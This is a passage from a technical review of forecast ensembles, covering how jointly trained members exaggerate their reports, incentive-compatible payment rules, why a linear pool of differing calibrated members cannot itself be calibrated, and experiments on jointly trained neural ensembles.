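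In the example with two noisy measurements, if the members start from honest reports and take turns switching to their best response, the factor on *s* moves from 1/2 to 3/4, then 5/8, then 11/16, and converges to 2/3. The theorem applies when members can freely choose a report for each signal. But the loss is not convex in the weights of a neural network, so training can still stall at a worse solution.

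Ho and Chu's proof that the solution is unique requires a positive definite cost matrix, which means that every change in the decisions contributes a positive quadratic term to the loss. A blend with λ below 1 meets this condition, but the pooled loss does not, because members can shift their forecasts by offsets that cancel without changing the pooled loss.

Person-by-person optimality is a weak condition in very large teams. Sanjari and Yüksel point out that changing the rules of finitely many members of an infinite team has no effect on the expected loss. The effect is already small with 50 members. If one of them went back from reporting 0.98*s* to the honest *s*/2, the pool's error would rise only from 0.0196 to 0.0198, compared with 0.255 if all of them did. Because each member of a large ensemble has so little effect on the pooled loss, its report may be far from its best response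 after a limited amount of training.

### Extremizing before or after the pool

People who combine human forecasts found that averages are often too cautious, and they deal with this after pooling. Extremizing means moving the average closer to 0 or 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the transformation

$$t(p)=\frac{p^{a}}{p^{a}+(1-p)^{a}},$$

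which multiplies the log-odds by *a*. With *a* = 2.5, an average of 0.60 becomes 0.73. In a study of forecasts about international events, they found that values of *a* above 1 improved the Brier score of the combined forecast.

One of their two reasons for extremizing is random error near the ends of the scale. If the right answer is 0.99, errors can go much further down than up, so the mean is too low. The median should not suffer from this, but to their surprise extremizing improved the median as well. They explain this by arguing that forecasters allow for information they know they lack. Someone who says 0.6 might be much more confident with all the evidence. If everyone says 0.6 from different evidence, somebody who knew this would be entitled to far more confidence than 0.6, even though no forecaster has made a mistake and each may be well calibrated.

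The honest pool of noisy measurements has to be multiplied by 4/3 to become the best forecast, and this factor approaches 2 as more members join. Satopää and Ungar (2015) propose a linear correction of this kind for real-valued forecasts. They argue that a weighted average does not behave as if it collected the forecasters' information, and that it should therefore move away from the marginal mean, which is 0 in the example. Satopää and colleagues (2014) note that averages can improve when allowed to leave the range of the individual forecasts. For example, two honest reports of 0.70 in the yes-or-no example should produce a pool of 0.84.

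Joint training with a fixed average teaches the members to extremize their own reports. For two noisy measurements, the pool is the same whether the members learn to report 2*s*/3 or an engineer multiplies the average of honest reports by 4/3, but in the second case each member still has a forecast of its own. For the five members that see "yes" or "no", applying Baron and colleagues' transformation with *a* = 5 to the average of honest reports gives an error of 0.121, against 0.132 for joint training, because the limits on each member's report do not constrain the transformation.

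The right correction depends on the group. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the judgments were already much too extreme. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* defines extremizing as a move away from the base rate instead of one half. On several public data sets, its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. This happened much more often when the forecasts lay on both sides of the base rate.

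An engineer could also train the correction and the members together. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), a study of scores as training rewards for language models, suggests jointly optimizing ensemble members and their aggregator as future work. A proper score on the pool would not make such members honest. If each member reports *a* times its signal and the average is multiplied by a trainable number *k*, the loss fixes only the product *ka*, at 2/3. The honest solution has *a* = 1/2 and *k* = 4/3, but the loss is the same with *a* = −2/3 and *k* = −1, where each member's report goes down when its signal goes up.

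### Paying for marginal contribution

Joint training gives every member the same loss, which resembles a profit-sharing plan. Groves observes that profit sharing does not distinguish employees who decide well from those who do not, since everyone shares the cost of a bad decision. A natural remedy is to reward each member for its marginal contribution, which is the pool's score with that member minus the pool's score without it.

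This better measures which members helped, but it leaves the best report unchanged. The score of the pool without member *i* does not depend on *r*ᵢ, so subtracting it does not change the slope of the member's expected reward. The best report is still *M* times the member's belief minus the expected reports of the others. For a network trained by gradient descent, the expected updates are also the same.

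Groves showed that compensation rules can lead managers to send truthful information to the head of an organization. But he defines optimal behaviour for the whole organization, including the head's decisions. A fixed average is like a head who doesn't adjust for how cautious the messages are. If the pooling rule instead multiplies the average of the two reports by 4/3, and the other member is honest, then the honest report, *s*/2, is also the best one. Rewarding members for their marginal contribution can therefore encourage truthful reports when the pooling rule already makes the best use of them.

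*Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) describes a conflict between rewarding truthful forecasts and rewarding contributions to the combined forecast. It cites a result about payment rules that are both truthful and "normal", meaning that a better score for one seller never raises another seller's pay. Any such rule must be a sum of separate terms for the sellers' individual scores. A rule that pays for marginal contribution cannot meet this requirement, because marginal contribution depends on how the forecasts interact. The market therefore pays for individual accuracy, and a seller's pay does not track its influence on the combined forecast. In the paper's real-world test, one seller had low weights for the lower and upper quantiles for most of the year but earned almost as much as the best-paid seller. Another received large weights and came eighth in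 total reward.

### A claim that marginal-contribution pay makes truth dominant

In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, Wang (2026) makes a much stronger claim for this kind of reward. Wang calls it the VCG mechanism, after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, and states as a theorem that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a member whatever the others report.

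In the appendix proof, Wang first notes, correctly, that the baseline does not depend on the member's report, so the member does best by maximizing the value of the pooled decision. Wang then asserts without argument that this value is highest when the pool is accurate, that accuracy requires truthful reports, and that this holds regardless of what the other members report. A small example contradicts this second step.

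Suppose two members have equal weights and the system raises an alarm when the pool exceeds 0.3. The loss is 7 for a missed event and 3 for a false alarm, so 0.3 is the right threshold for a correct probability. The first member's belief is 0.5. The second always reports 0, so its report contains no information.

| First member's report | Pool | Alarm | Expected cost | Expected marginal contribution |
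|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (truth) | 0.25 | no | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | yes | 1.5 | 2 |

Exaggerating is better for both the member and the system. The example does not depend on the threshold. Under squared error, the best report is 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1, which brings the pool to 0.5.

Wang's simulations also cast doubt on the theorem. They measure the ratio of events the system misses when members play strategically to events it misses when they report truthfully. Wang gives a ratio of 1.00 for the mechanism, but this figure assumes that members end up reporting truthfully. When five members repeatedly chose their best response to one another for 20 rounds, the ratio averaged between 6.7 and 8.9 for correlations of 0.2 and above. Wang attributes this to too few rounds. But if truthful reporting were a dominant strategy, it would be every member's best response in the first round. Wang also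 describes the mechanism as the best of those studied under this kind of play, but in the same table, a rule that rewards members for agreeing with the others had a ratio of 1.0 at every correlation.

The paper's other main claim is that members scored individually by the Brier score misreport when their beliefs are correlated, which would mean that independent training is not individually proper. Wang defines a member's belief as the probability of the event given its signal, then assumes that the probability given everyone's beliefs is their average. Under that assumption, the probability given one member's belief alone is the average of that belief and the expected beliefs of the others. Wang treats this probability as a misreport, but acknowledges that it is the member's true conditional expectation, which a proper score should make it report. The report differs only from a number that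 Wang's model wrongly labels the member's belief. The difference also averages out to zero when the members' beliefs have the same mean, so it does not produce the systematic underreporting that Wang derives.

A rule that secures truthful reports has to remove the member's interest in moving the pool. According to *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Boutilier showed in 2011 that experts report truthfully if they receive compensation for the effect of their forecasts on decisions and a strictly proper score on the forecast itself. The compensation cancels the incentive to correct the others, and the individual score then makes the true probability the only best report.

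### Sharing a fixed pot

Another way to assign credit is to divide a fixed pot in proportion to the probability that each member gave to the actual outcome. Let a member with weight *w* report *p*, and let the weighted linear pool be *q*. If the event happens, the member receives the share *wp*/*q*, and otherwise *w*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). With a belief of *b*, it expects

$$w\Big[b\,\frac{p}{q}+(1-b)\,\frac{1-p}{1-q}\Big].$$

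If the member is too small to move the pool, this is linear in *p*, so the best report is at one end. The member should put all its probability on the outcome that the pool underrates most relative to the member's belief. Suppose the pool's forecast of a flood is 10% and the member's belief is 30%. An honest report earns 1.44*w* on average, while reporting that a flood is certain earns 3*w*, even though the member considers a flood unlikely.

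If members are instead rewarded with the logarithm of their share, a member with little weight does best with a nearly honest report. When the event happens, the log of *wp*/*q* is log *w* + log *p* − log *q*. The middle term is the member's own log score, and a member with little weight has almost no influence on the other two terms. If its belief is 0.6 and the rest of the ensemble reports 0.5, its best report is 0.599 with 1% of the weight. With half of the weight, its best report is about 0.567, because its own report now moves the pool noticeably.

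Members exaggerate under the plain share partly because a single number is both their probability and their bet. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes a design in which each language model submits a probability and a separate wager, so its probability does not have to reflect the size of its stake.

### Markets that score each report

The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rules also reward improvement, but participants report one after another. Each sees the current forecast and may replace it. Once the outcome is known, each receives the score of its own forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced.

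This looks much like marginal-contribution pay, since the participant again cannot change the baseline, which here is the earlier score. But the new report becomes the whole forecast, whereas in an ensemble it is one part of an average. A strictly proper score therefore makes a participant's own probability its best report, provided that it takes only one turn.

With the two noisy measurements, the first participant reports *s*₁/2. The second doubles this to recover *s*₁, adds its own signal, and reports (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/3. The expected error falls from 1 to 0.500 and then to 0.333, and the market ends with the same forecast as joint training. Each report is an honest forecast given what the participant knew at the time. But payment depends on the order. The first participant earns 0.500 on average and the second 0.167, although their signals are equally good. A participant with several turns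 may also gain by misleading the others early and correcting the forecast later.

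## Why a linear pool and its differing members cannot all be calibrated

Members that exaggerate their reports to correct a linear pool are miscalibrated, as the examples with private signals showed. More generally, whenever the members of a linear pool disagree, either the pool or at least one member is miscalibrated, whatever the members' information or training.

### The result and its conditions

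Hora proved in 2004 that if two forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, are given as whole distributions, differ from each other and are both calibrated, then no weighted average of them is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting obtained a related result for yes-or-no events in 2010, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) covers both cases with one theorem. The theorem applies to two or more members with positive weights that sum to one, provided every pair of members differs in at least some cases. If all the members are calibrated over the same cases, the pool is overdispersed, meaning its forecasts are too uncertain.

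The proof for a continuous quantity uses the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the outcome falls. If a forecaster is calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their variance is 1/12. The percentile under a linear pool is the average of the percentiles under its members. If the members are calibrated but differ, their percentiles are not perfectly correlated, so the average has a variance below 1/12 and outcomes fall too often near the middle of the pooled distribution.

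Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools do well in practice. Real members are often overconfident, and pooling them adds some of the uncertainty they lack.

### A proof for yes-or-no events

If member *j* is calibrated, then among the cases where it outputs *p*ⱼ, the outcome *y* averages *p*ⱼ. The product *p*ⱼ*y* therefore has the same average as *p*ⱼ². Averaging over the members gives

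$$E[\bar p\,y]=\frac{1}{M}\sum_j E[p_j^2].$$

If the pool is calibrated too, the same reasoning applies to the pool's own output, so

$$E[\bar p\,y]=E[\bar p^2].$$

Both equations can hold only if their right-hand sides are equal. But the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is the spread, so the right-hand sides differ by the expected spread. The spread is never negative, and its expected value is zero only if the members agree with probability 1. The same proof works for unequal weights if the averages are weighted.

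The argument also shows how much miscalibration there must be. For any forecaster, consider the quantity *E*[*p*(*y* − *p*)], which is zero if the forecaster is calibrated. For a forecaster that is right on average, it is negative if high probabilities tend to be too high and low ones too low (overconfidence), and positive in the opposite case. Since the terms with *y* cancel, every linear pool satisfies

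$$E[\bar p\,(y-\bar p)]=\frac{1}{M}\sum_j E[p_j(y-p_j)]+E[\text{spread}].$$

If the members are calibrated, the first term on the right is zero and the pool is underconfident by the expected spread. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, likewise finds that, for a broad family of scores that includes the Brier score, a linear pool of calibrated members is underconfident by an amount that depends on their disagreement.

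Joint training instead scores the pool with a proper rule, so at the ideal minimum the pool is calibrated and the left side is zero. The members' average must then equal the negative of the expected spread. If the members still disagree, at least one of them fails the calibration test.

One member may still be calibrated. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 in half of the cases and 0.7 in the other half. If the first member always outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, their equal-weight pool matches the true probability in every case. The first member is calibrated because its output always equals the base rate, while the second is badly overconfident.

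For a single member, a negative value can also mean that all its probabilities are too high. When the pool is calibrated, such biases average to zero across the members. A straight line fitted to the outcomes in a merged record of all the members' forecasts therefore has a slope below 1, by an amount equal to the expected spread divided by the variance of the forecasts.

### A small frequency table

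The table shows 400 cases and two ensembles of two members each.

| Cases | Events | Ensemble A: members | Ensemble A: pool | Ensemble B: members | Ensemble B: pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 |

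In ensemble A, the first member outputs 0.7 in the first two rows. These rows contain 140 events in 200 cases, so the member is calibrated at that output. The same check shows that its other output and the second member are calibrated too. But when the pool is 0.7, the event happens 90% of the time. The members are 0.2 away from the pool in half of the cases, so the expected spread is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, and the pool is underconfident by this amount.

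In ensemble B, the pool is right in every row, but the members output 0.9 for events that happen 70% of the time and 0.1 for events that happen 30% of the time. The expected spread is 0.08, and each member's *E*[*p*(*y* − *p*)] is −0.08. The slope in the merged record is 0.5 because the forecasts differ by 0.8 and the frequencies by only 0.4.

If each member output either 0.8 or 0.2, both the members and the pool would be miscalibrated. When both members output 0.8, the pool would be too low by 0.1, but across all the cases where a given member outputs 0.8, that forecast would be too high by 0.1. The expected spread would be 0.045, of which the pool's underconfidence accounts for 0.015 and the members' overconfidence for 0.030.

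### Weaker and stronger calibration

Wu and Gales (2021) prove in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that members with what they call global calibration always form a globally calibrated ensemble. This does not contradict the theorem, because global calibration is a much weaker property. It requires only that a forecaster's average probability for each class over the whole dataset equal the frequency of that class. If every member's average equals that frequency, the average of those averages does too. In the table, both pools and all four members are globally calibrated, since every average is 0.5 and the event happens in 200 of the 400 cases.

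Wu and Gales call global calibration the minimum requirement. They show that an ensemble is calibrated in the stronger sense if its members are calibrated and all assign each probability to the same inputs. This result does not contradict the theorem either, because such members agree on every input.

Auto-calibration is a stronger property than ordinary calibration when there are more than two classes. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, whenever it issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Gneiting and Ranjan give an example of a forecaster that passes the percentile check but is not auto-calibrated. It alternates at random between two forecasts that both give the first class a probability of 50%. The first class occurs in half of all cases, but it occurs 75% of the time after one forecast and 25% of the time after the other. For a yes-or-no event, the percentile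 check, auto-calibration and ordinary calibration are equivalent. With more classes, auto-calibration implies that the probabilities for each class are calibrated, so the proof above applies to each class separately.

Engineers often check only the class to which a network assigns the highest probability. A network is globally calibrated for this top class if its average confidence in its predictions equals its accuracy. Averaging the forecasts of calibrated networks doesn't always preserve this property. In ensemble A, each member is 70% confident in the outcome it predicts and is right 70% of the time. Their pool is also right 70% of the time, but its average confidence is only 60%.

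Wu and Gales prove that if the members and the pool are all calibrated, so that each one's confidence equals its accuracy, the pool is no more accurate than its average member. The pool's confidence in its prediction is the average probability that the members give to the predicted class, and no member gives that class a higher probability than it gives its own top class. So the pool's confidence cannot exceed the members' average confidence, and under calibration the same limit applies to accuracy. An ensemble that is more accurate than its average member must therefore have either an underconfident pool or some member whose confidence does not match its accuracy.

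### Temperature scaling before pooling

Wu and Gales also tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For each of four network designs, they pooled ten networks. Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a temperature, and a higher temperature makes its probabilities less extreme. When the members had the temperature that calibrated them best, their pool was underconfident. The temperature that best calibrated the pool was consistently lower.

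Expected calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence in its top class and its accuracy at that confidence. For LeNet, an old and small design, the pool's error was 11.6 percentage points without scaling, 3.2 when each member had its own temperature, and 2.2 when a single temperature was applied to the pool. For the Wide ResNet design, the figures were 3.2, 1.9 and 1.8, while the error barely changed for one of the two DenseNet designs.

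The temperatures in this comparison were chosen to minimise calibration error, which is not a proper score, on validation images. For the other DenseNet design, scaling the pool lowered the measured calibration error from 2.5 to 1.8 points but slightly worsened the log loss, from 0.670 to 0.685.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt ran a broader test in November 2025 and chose temperatures by log loss. They trained four-member ensembles for image and graph classification and eight-member ensembles for tabular and text classification. They trained all members independently, so only the choice of temperature could be joint. Individual scaling gave each member the temperature that minimised its own log loss on held-out data. Joint scaling gave all members the single temperature that minimised the pool's log loss. The table shows test losses when all members held out the same 5% of the data.

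| Task | Members, unscaled | Members, individual | Members, joint | Pool, unscaled | Pool, individual | Pool, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10) | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Graphs (NCI1) | 0.472 | 0.465 | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.443 |
| Tabular (Covertype) | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Text (AG News) | 0.322 | 0.289 | 0.314 | 0.235 | 0.242 | 0.234 |

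The conflict is clearest for text, where individual scaling lowered the members' calibration error from 3.8 to 1.6 points but raised the pool's from 2.1 to 4.2. For images, joint scaling gave the pool its lowest calibration error, 0.5 points, and the members their highest, 1.7. For tabular data, the choice of method made almost no difference. The members there had nearly the same loss as their pool, which suggests that they mostly agreed.

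The graph results fit less well. Individual scaling lowered the members' log loss but raised their calibration error from 3.9 to 5.0 points. The held-out 5% contained only about 160 graphs, so the temperatures were probably imprecise.

Joint scaling did much worse with smaller validation sets. With 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training data held out, or 100 images, it gave the pool an average loss of 1.05, with a standard error of 0.91, against 0.130 without scaling. From 0.5% upwards, the jointly scaled loss was stable at about 0.129. Holding out more data eventually hurt the ensemble because the members had less to learn from, and at 20% the pool's loss was about 0.145 whichever method was used.

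For graphs, scaling helped most when the validation set was very large. With half of the data held out, the pool's loss was 0.559 without scaling, 0.482 with individual scaling and 0.478 with joint scaling. With 1% held out, both methods made the pool worse. Fredsgaard and Schmidt generally found that holding out 1–5% of the data worked best. When a larger share was necessary, they could limit the harm by giving members different validation sets that overlapped only with those of their neighbours. With half of the data held out per member, this lowered the jointly scaled loss for graphs from 0.478 to 0.432.

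Their experiments on early stopping show a similar conflict, even though the outputs weren't adjusted after training. When they stopped training all members once the pool stopped improving, the members trained for longer than they would have if each had been stopped separately. This improved the pool's log loss and accuracy. The average member also became more accurate, but its log loss and calibration generally got worse. Tuning an ensemble as a whole can therefore worsen its members' calibration even if they never share a training loss.

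### Correcting the pool instead

Engineers can also leave the members alone and correct the pool, for example by extremizing it. Using a different kind of average does not solve the problem in general. Krüger shows that averaging the quantiles of auto-calibrated forecasts, instead of their probabilities, does not produce an auto-calibrated forecast either. For yes-or-no events, Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera considered rules that transform the members' probabilities, average the transformed values and transform the average back, as a logarithmic pool does. In 1995 they proved, for several special cases, that no such rule with positive weights summing to one can give the right probability for every combination of forecasts from calibrated members that differ. They conjectured that this holds broadly, and Gneiting and Ranjan agree.

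Weights that sum to more than one can solve the problem. In an example from Gneiting and Ranjan, each of two members receives one of two independent normal quantities, and the event's probability depends on the sum of the quantities. The correct rule converts each member's probability to a z-score, multiplies it by a weight above 1, adds the results and converts the sum back to a probability. If both quantities have a variance of 1, two calibrated forecasts of 0.70 combine to 0.93.

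The beta-transformed pool, which Ranjan and Gneiting introduced in 2010, is a more flexible correction. It first takes an ordinary linear pool and then passes the result through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution:

$$\text{final forecast}=B_{\alpha,\beta}(\bar p).$$

If α and β are both 1, the function leaves the pool unchanged. If they are equal and above 1, it pushes the pool away from 0.5, toward 0 or 1. In ensemble A, setting both to 5 turns the pool's 0.7 into 0.90 and its 0.3 into 0.10, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The final forecast is then correct in every row to two decimals, and both members are still calibrated.

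Gneiting and Ranjan tested the method on simulated forecasts of a continuous quantity. Three calibrated forecasters shared one piece of information, and each also had a piece of its own. They fitted the pools to 500 cases and tested them on another 500. The best forecaster had a log loss of 1.992, the linear pool 1.922 and the beta-transformed pool 1.886. The variance of the percentiles, which should be 0.083, was 0.066 for the linear pool and 0.084 for the beta-transformed pool.

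Another method is to narrow every forecaster's distribution by a common factor before pooling. The best factor, 0.78, gave a log loss of 1.892, almost as good as the beta transformation, and the combined forecasts were similar. But narrowing a calibrated distribution makes it overconfident, so this method corrects the pool by making its members miscalibrated.

In 2021, Rahaman and Thiéry proposed a method for neural classifiers called pool-then-calibrate. It averages the members' probabilities, takes the logarithm of the result and applies one temperature to it. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared this with joint scaling of the members, using a 5% validation set. The two methods had nearly the same best temperatures, log losses and calibration errors, but the comparison used only one random seed and could easily miss small differences. Unlike scaling the members, scaling after pooling never changes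 the predicted class.

Fitting a correction to the pool requires data that no member used for training, and small validation sets can give poor estimates here too. The right correction depends on the group, so adding, removing or retraining a member may require a new fit. A beta transformation has only two parameters and a temperature only one, so neither can guarantee calibration at every probability level.

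A correction based only on the pool also cannot use the individual forecasts behind it. Suppose two members have independent signals and the event has a base rate of one half. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.7 should combine to 0.84, while forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 should combine to 0.90. Both pairs average 0.7, so any correction applied to the pool gives them the same final forecast. Adding the members' log-odds would distinguish them, but that is only right if the signals are independent.

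## Experiments on neural ensembles trained on their average

The calculations so far describe the outputs that a loss favours or permits. Real networks have limited capacity, learn from a finite set of examples and usually stop training before reaching an optimum, so experiments are needed to find out what joint training does to the members of an ensemble. The main experiments on neural ensembles date from 2020 to 2023.

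Earlier reports on joint training conflicted. Jeffares and colleagues recount that Lee and colleagues got poor results in 2015 with both kinds of pool, while Dutt and colleagues later reported excellent results from two of their three methods. Webb and colleagues showed that the two successful methods actually trained the networks independently. One averaged the members' log losses, which is the independent loss by definition. The other averaged the members' log-probabilities but did not rescale the resulting probabilities to sum to one. The negative logarithm of an unscaled geometric mean is the mean of the members' log losses, so each network again learned only from its own error. The third method, which averaged raw scores, did train the networks jointly and performed badly.

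### Small networks gain and large ones lose

Webb and colleagues first compared ways to allocate about 815,000 parameters on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes. A single network with 1,024 hidden units had an error rate of 10.2%. An ensemble of 256 networks with four hidden units each had an error rate of 16.3% after independent training but 10.3% at λ = 0.95. Fully joint training did almost as well. A network with four hidden units is too small to separate ten classes well, but a loss on the pool allows such networks to learn different parts of the task. When the members had 16 or 64 hidden units, λ made less difference.

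They then trained DenseNets, a much larger design, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The table gives the pool's error rate in percent.

| λ | 16 smaller members | 8 medium members | 4 larger members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 19.9 | 17.8 |
| 0.5 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| 0.9 | 25.9 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| 1 | 29.6 | 25.7 | 22.1 |

Joint training did worst in every column, and independent training did best for all but the smaller members. In another experiment, with 16 convolutional networks of 70,000 to 1.2 million parameters each, the best λ fell steadily as the members got larger.

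Webb and colleagues conclude that joint training tends to fail when the members have far more capacity than they need. The DenseNet results only partly fit this conclusion. The gap between λ = 0 and λ = 1 is 4.6 points for the smaller members, 5.8 for the medium ones and 4.3 for the larger ones. The number of members also varies with their size.

### Model dominance

In the jointly trained DenseNets, one member did well by itself on both training and test images, while the others all did poorly. Webb and colleagues call this model dominance. It appeared abruptly at λ = 1 and did not occur in the ensembles of tiny networks. The member with the lowest error after three passes through the data always dominated at the end.

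They trace the effect to the logarithmic pool, in which one very confident member can move the forecast alone. Suppose three of four members have learned nothing and output 0.5 for a yes-or-no event. To bring the pool to 0.99 (a log-odds of 4.6), the fourth member needs a log-odds of 18.4, or a probability of about 0.99999999. Once it gets there, the pool is nearly right, the gradient that all four share is close to zero, and the other three stop learning. In one jointly trained ensemble of ten convolutional networks, only one network had developed strong first-layer filters.

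Some members of an ensemble can therefore have a forecast of their own while others do not. The dominant member passes the information test and the others have no information to recover, as in the earlier two-member case where one member always output 0.5. An average over all the members would hide this difference.

### Removing members at λ = 0.99

Webb and colleagues also tested how much the 256 tiny networks depended on one another by dropping a random subset for each test image. The independently trained ensemble lost little accuracy, but many of its members were already redundant. The jointly trained ensemble was more accurate when complete but lost accuracy quickly as members were dropped. The ensemble trained at λ = 0.99 was as accurate as the jointly trained one and kept its accuracy even with more than half of its members missing.

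The members' average loss also rose steeply as λ approached 1. According to the curvature argument, members should differ by similar amounts at λ = 0.99 and λ = 1 if training stops as soon as the pool is good. These networks trained for up to 200 passes through the data, which probably gave the small individual loss time to take effect. The log score also has no upper limit, so even 1% of it can restrain a member that is confidently wrong.

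### Three tests for learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues looked for cancelling offsets in regression, where they are easiest to isolate. They trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four tabular datasets, varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and repeated each setting ten times.

They first measured the spread on test data. It stayed fairly low for most values of λ and rose sharply near 1, often to well above the pool's squared error. In those cases, the members were further from their average than the average was from the truth.

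Their second test removes constant offsets. For each member, it computes the average difference from the pool over all *N* inputs,

$$b_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f_j(x_i)-\bar f(x_i)\big),$$

and subtracts it from that member's outputs. These offsets sum to zero across members, so the pool does not change, and Jeffares and colleagues prove that no other set of constant offsets with this property lowers the spread further. At λ = 1, the correction typically removed about half of the spread.

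Suppose one of two members is above the pool by 0.3 on one input and by 0.1 on another, and the second member is below it by the same amounts. The spread is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. The first member's average offset is 0.2, and subtracting it leaves differences of 0.1 and −0.1 and a spread of 0.01. If the first member were instead 0.2 above the pool on one input and 0.2 below it on the other, its average offset would be zero and the test would remove nothing, even though the two members' differences would still cancel on each input. The half of the spread that remained after the test may therefore contain further cancelling offsets, mixed with real differences in what the members learned.

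In the third test, Jeffares and colleagues removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random, 100 times for each model. The pool's squared error rose considerably near λ = 1 and only slightly elsewhere. They treat this dependence as a separate sign of collusion, but for squared error it follows from the spread. Over all possible removals, the average of the *m* remaining members equals the full pool's output, so the expected rise in squared error is just the variance of that average:

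$$\text{expected rise}=\text{spread}\times\frac{M-m}{m(M-1)}.$$

With ten members and six removed, the fraction is 6/(4 × 9) = 1/6, so the error doubles on average if the spread is six times the pool's error. This holds whether the members differ because of private signals, random noise or something else. The first and third tests therefore measure the same thing, and only the offset test helps distinguish kinds of spread. The formula does not apply exactly to the tiny classifiers that Webb and colleagues tested, which they judged by error rate and combined in a logarithmic pool.

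The formula also helps explain why one remedy failed. Jeffares and colleagues dropped random members at each step of joint training to keep the rest from learning to rely on fixed partners. Under squared error, this adds the expected rise to the loss as a penalty on spread, which is the same as lowering λ. Dropping two of five members corresponds to λ = 5/6. Webb and colleagues cite a proof of such an equivalence and found that the equivalence does not extend to other losses. In the experiment by Jeffares and colleagues, which used CIFAR-10 and the log score, the spread fell considerably, but each member learned from fewer examples and became weaker, so the pool did not improve.

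### Whether the offsets explain the lost accuracy

Jeffares and colleagues compared independent and joint training on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using linear pools of eight network designs. Independent training did better for all eight. Five ResNet-18 networks classified 68.10% of the test images correctly after independent training and 62.74% after joint training. The gap was smallest for ResNet-34, the most accurate design (73.11% against 68.91%), and largest for SqueezeNet, the least accurate (56.25% against 42.69%). These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that joint training does most harm to members with spare capacity.

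On the CIFAR datasets, Jeffares and colleagues tracked the generalisation gap, which is the pool's loss on test data minus its loss on training data. The gap grew much larger under joint training. The jointly trained ensembles also reduced their training loss more slowly, which the researchers think may be because the two parts of the joint loss conflict. The spread on the training data rose early, and the members' own errors fell only later.

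They argue that cancelling offsets satisfy the training loss without providing real diversity, and that the ensemble then does worse on new data. But constant offsets cannot harm the pool, because they cancel on every input, including new ones. This is also why the offset test leaves the pool unchanged. Only offsets that vary with the input can cancel on the training data and fail to cancel elsewhere, and the offset test does not detect these. Averaging would also remove less error if the members had learned the same thing, but constant offsets do not cause that either.

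A large spread is not always harmful. On one of the four regression datasets, about posts on Facebook, the spread also rose sharply, but the pool's test error hardly changed. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a single feature contained almost all the predictive information, so real diversity would not have helped anyway.

The regression tests are also limited evidence about classifiers with a linear pool. Such a pool gives the labelled class a probability of 1 only if every member does. So if large networks fit all their training labels perfectly, their outputs on the training images cannot contain offsets that cancel, though the members may still disagree on new images.

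### Confident networks have little room to disagree

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues studied the effect of capacity on a larger scale in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023). They trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets. Nearly all the ensembles had four members in a linear pool. They used four methods to encourage or discourage disagreement, including the blended loss with weight λ.

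With the blended loss, encouraging disagreement improved 17 of 23 ensembles of small networks and harmed none, but it harmed 23 of 34 ensembles of large networks and improved 3. The other three methods gave broadly similar results. Discouraging disagreement more than independent training does made little difference to most ensembles of large networks, but it harmed more than half of the ensembles of small networks.

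On ImageNet, three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy when trained independently, 71.10% at λ = 0.5 and 70.16% at λ = 0.9. The 1.3-point loss at λ = 0.9 is much smaller than the 5.4-point loss Jeffares and colleagues found at λ = 1. But their five independently trained ResNet-18 networks were less accurate than these three, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

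Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to predictions that are already confident and correct. When a linear pool is nearly certain, its members can hardly disagree without making it less confident, because of the limits on probabilities described earlier. They found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which encouraging disagreement had increased it the most.

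If this explanation is right, the harm should disappear when outputs have no upper limit. Abe and colleagues tested this by training large networks with squared error instead of the log score, and encouraging disagreement improved 12 of 16 ensembles. But the explanation cannot account for the poor results that Webb and colleagues got with DenseNets, because their logarithmic pool puts no limit on its members' log-odds.

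### Joint training on repeated brain recordings

A more recent paper, *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues, 2026), reports the opposite result in most settings. The experiments used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. In most of the data, a person listened to an audiobook, and the task was to identify a speech sound or word from the brain recording. A single recording, or trial, is very noisy, so researchers combine several trials of the same sound.

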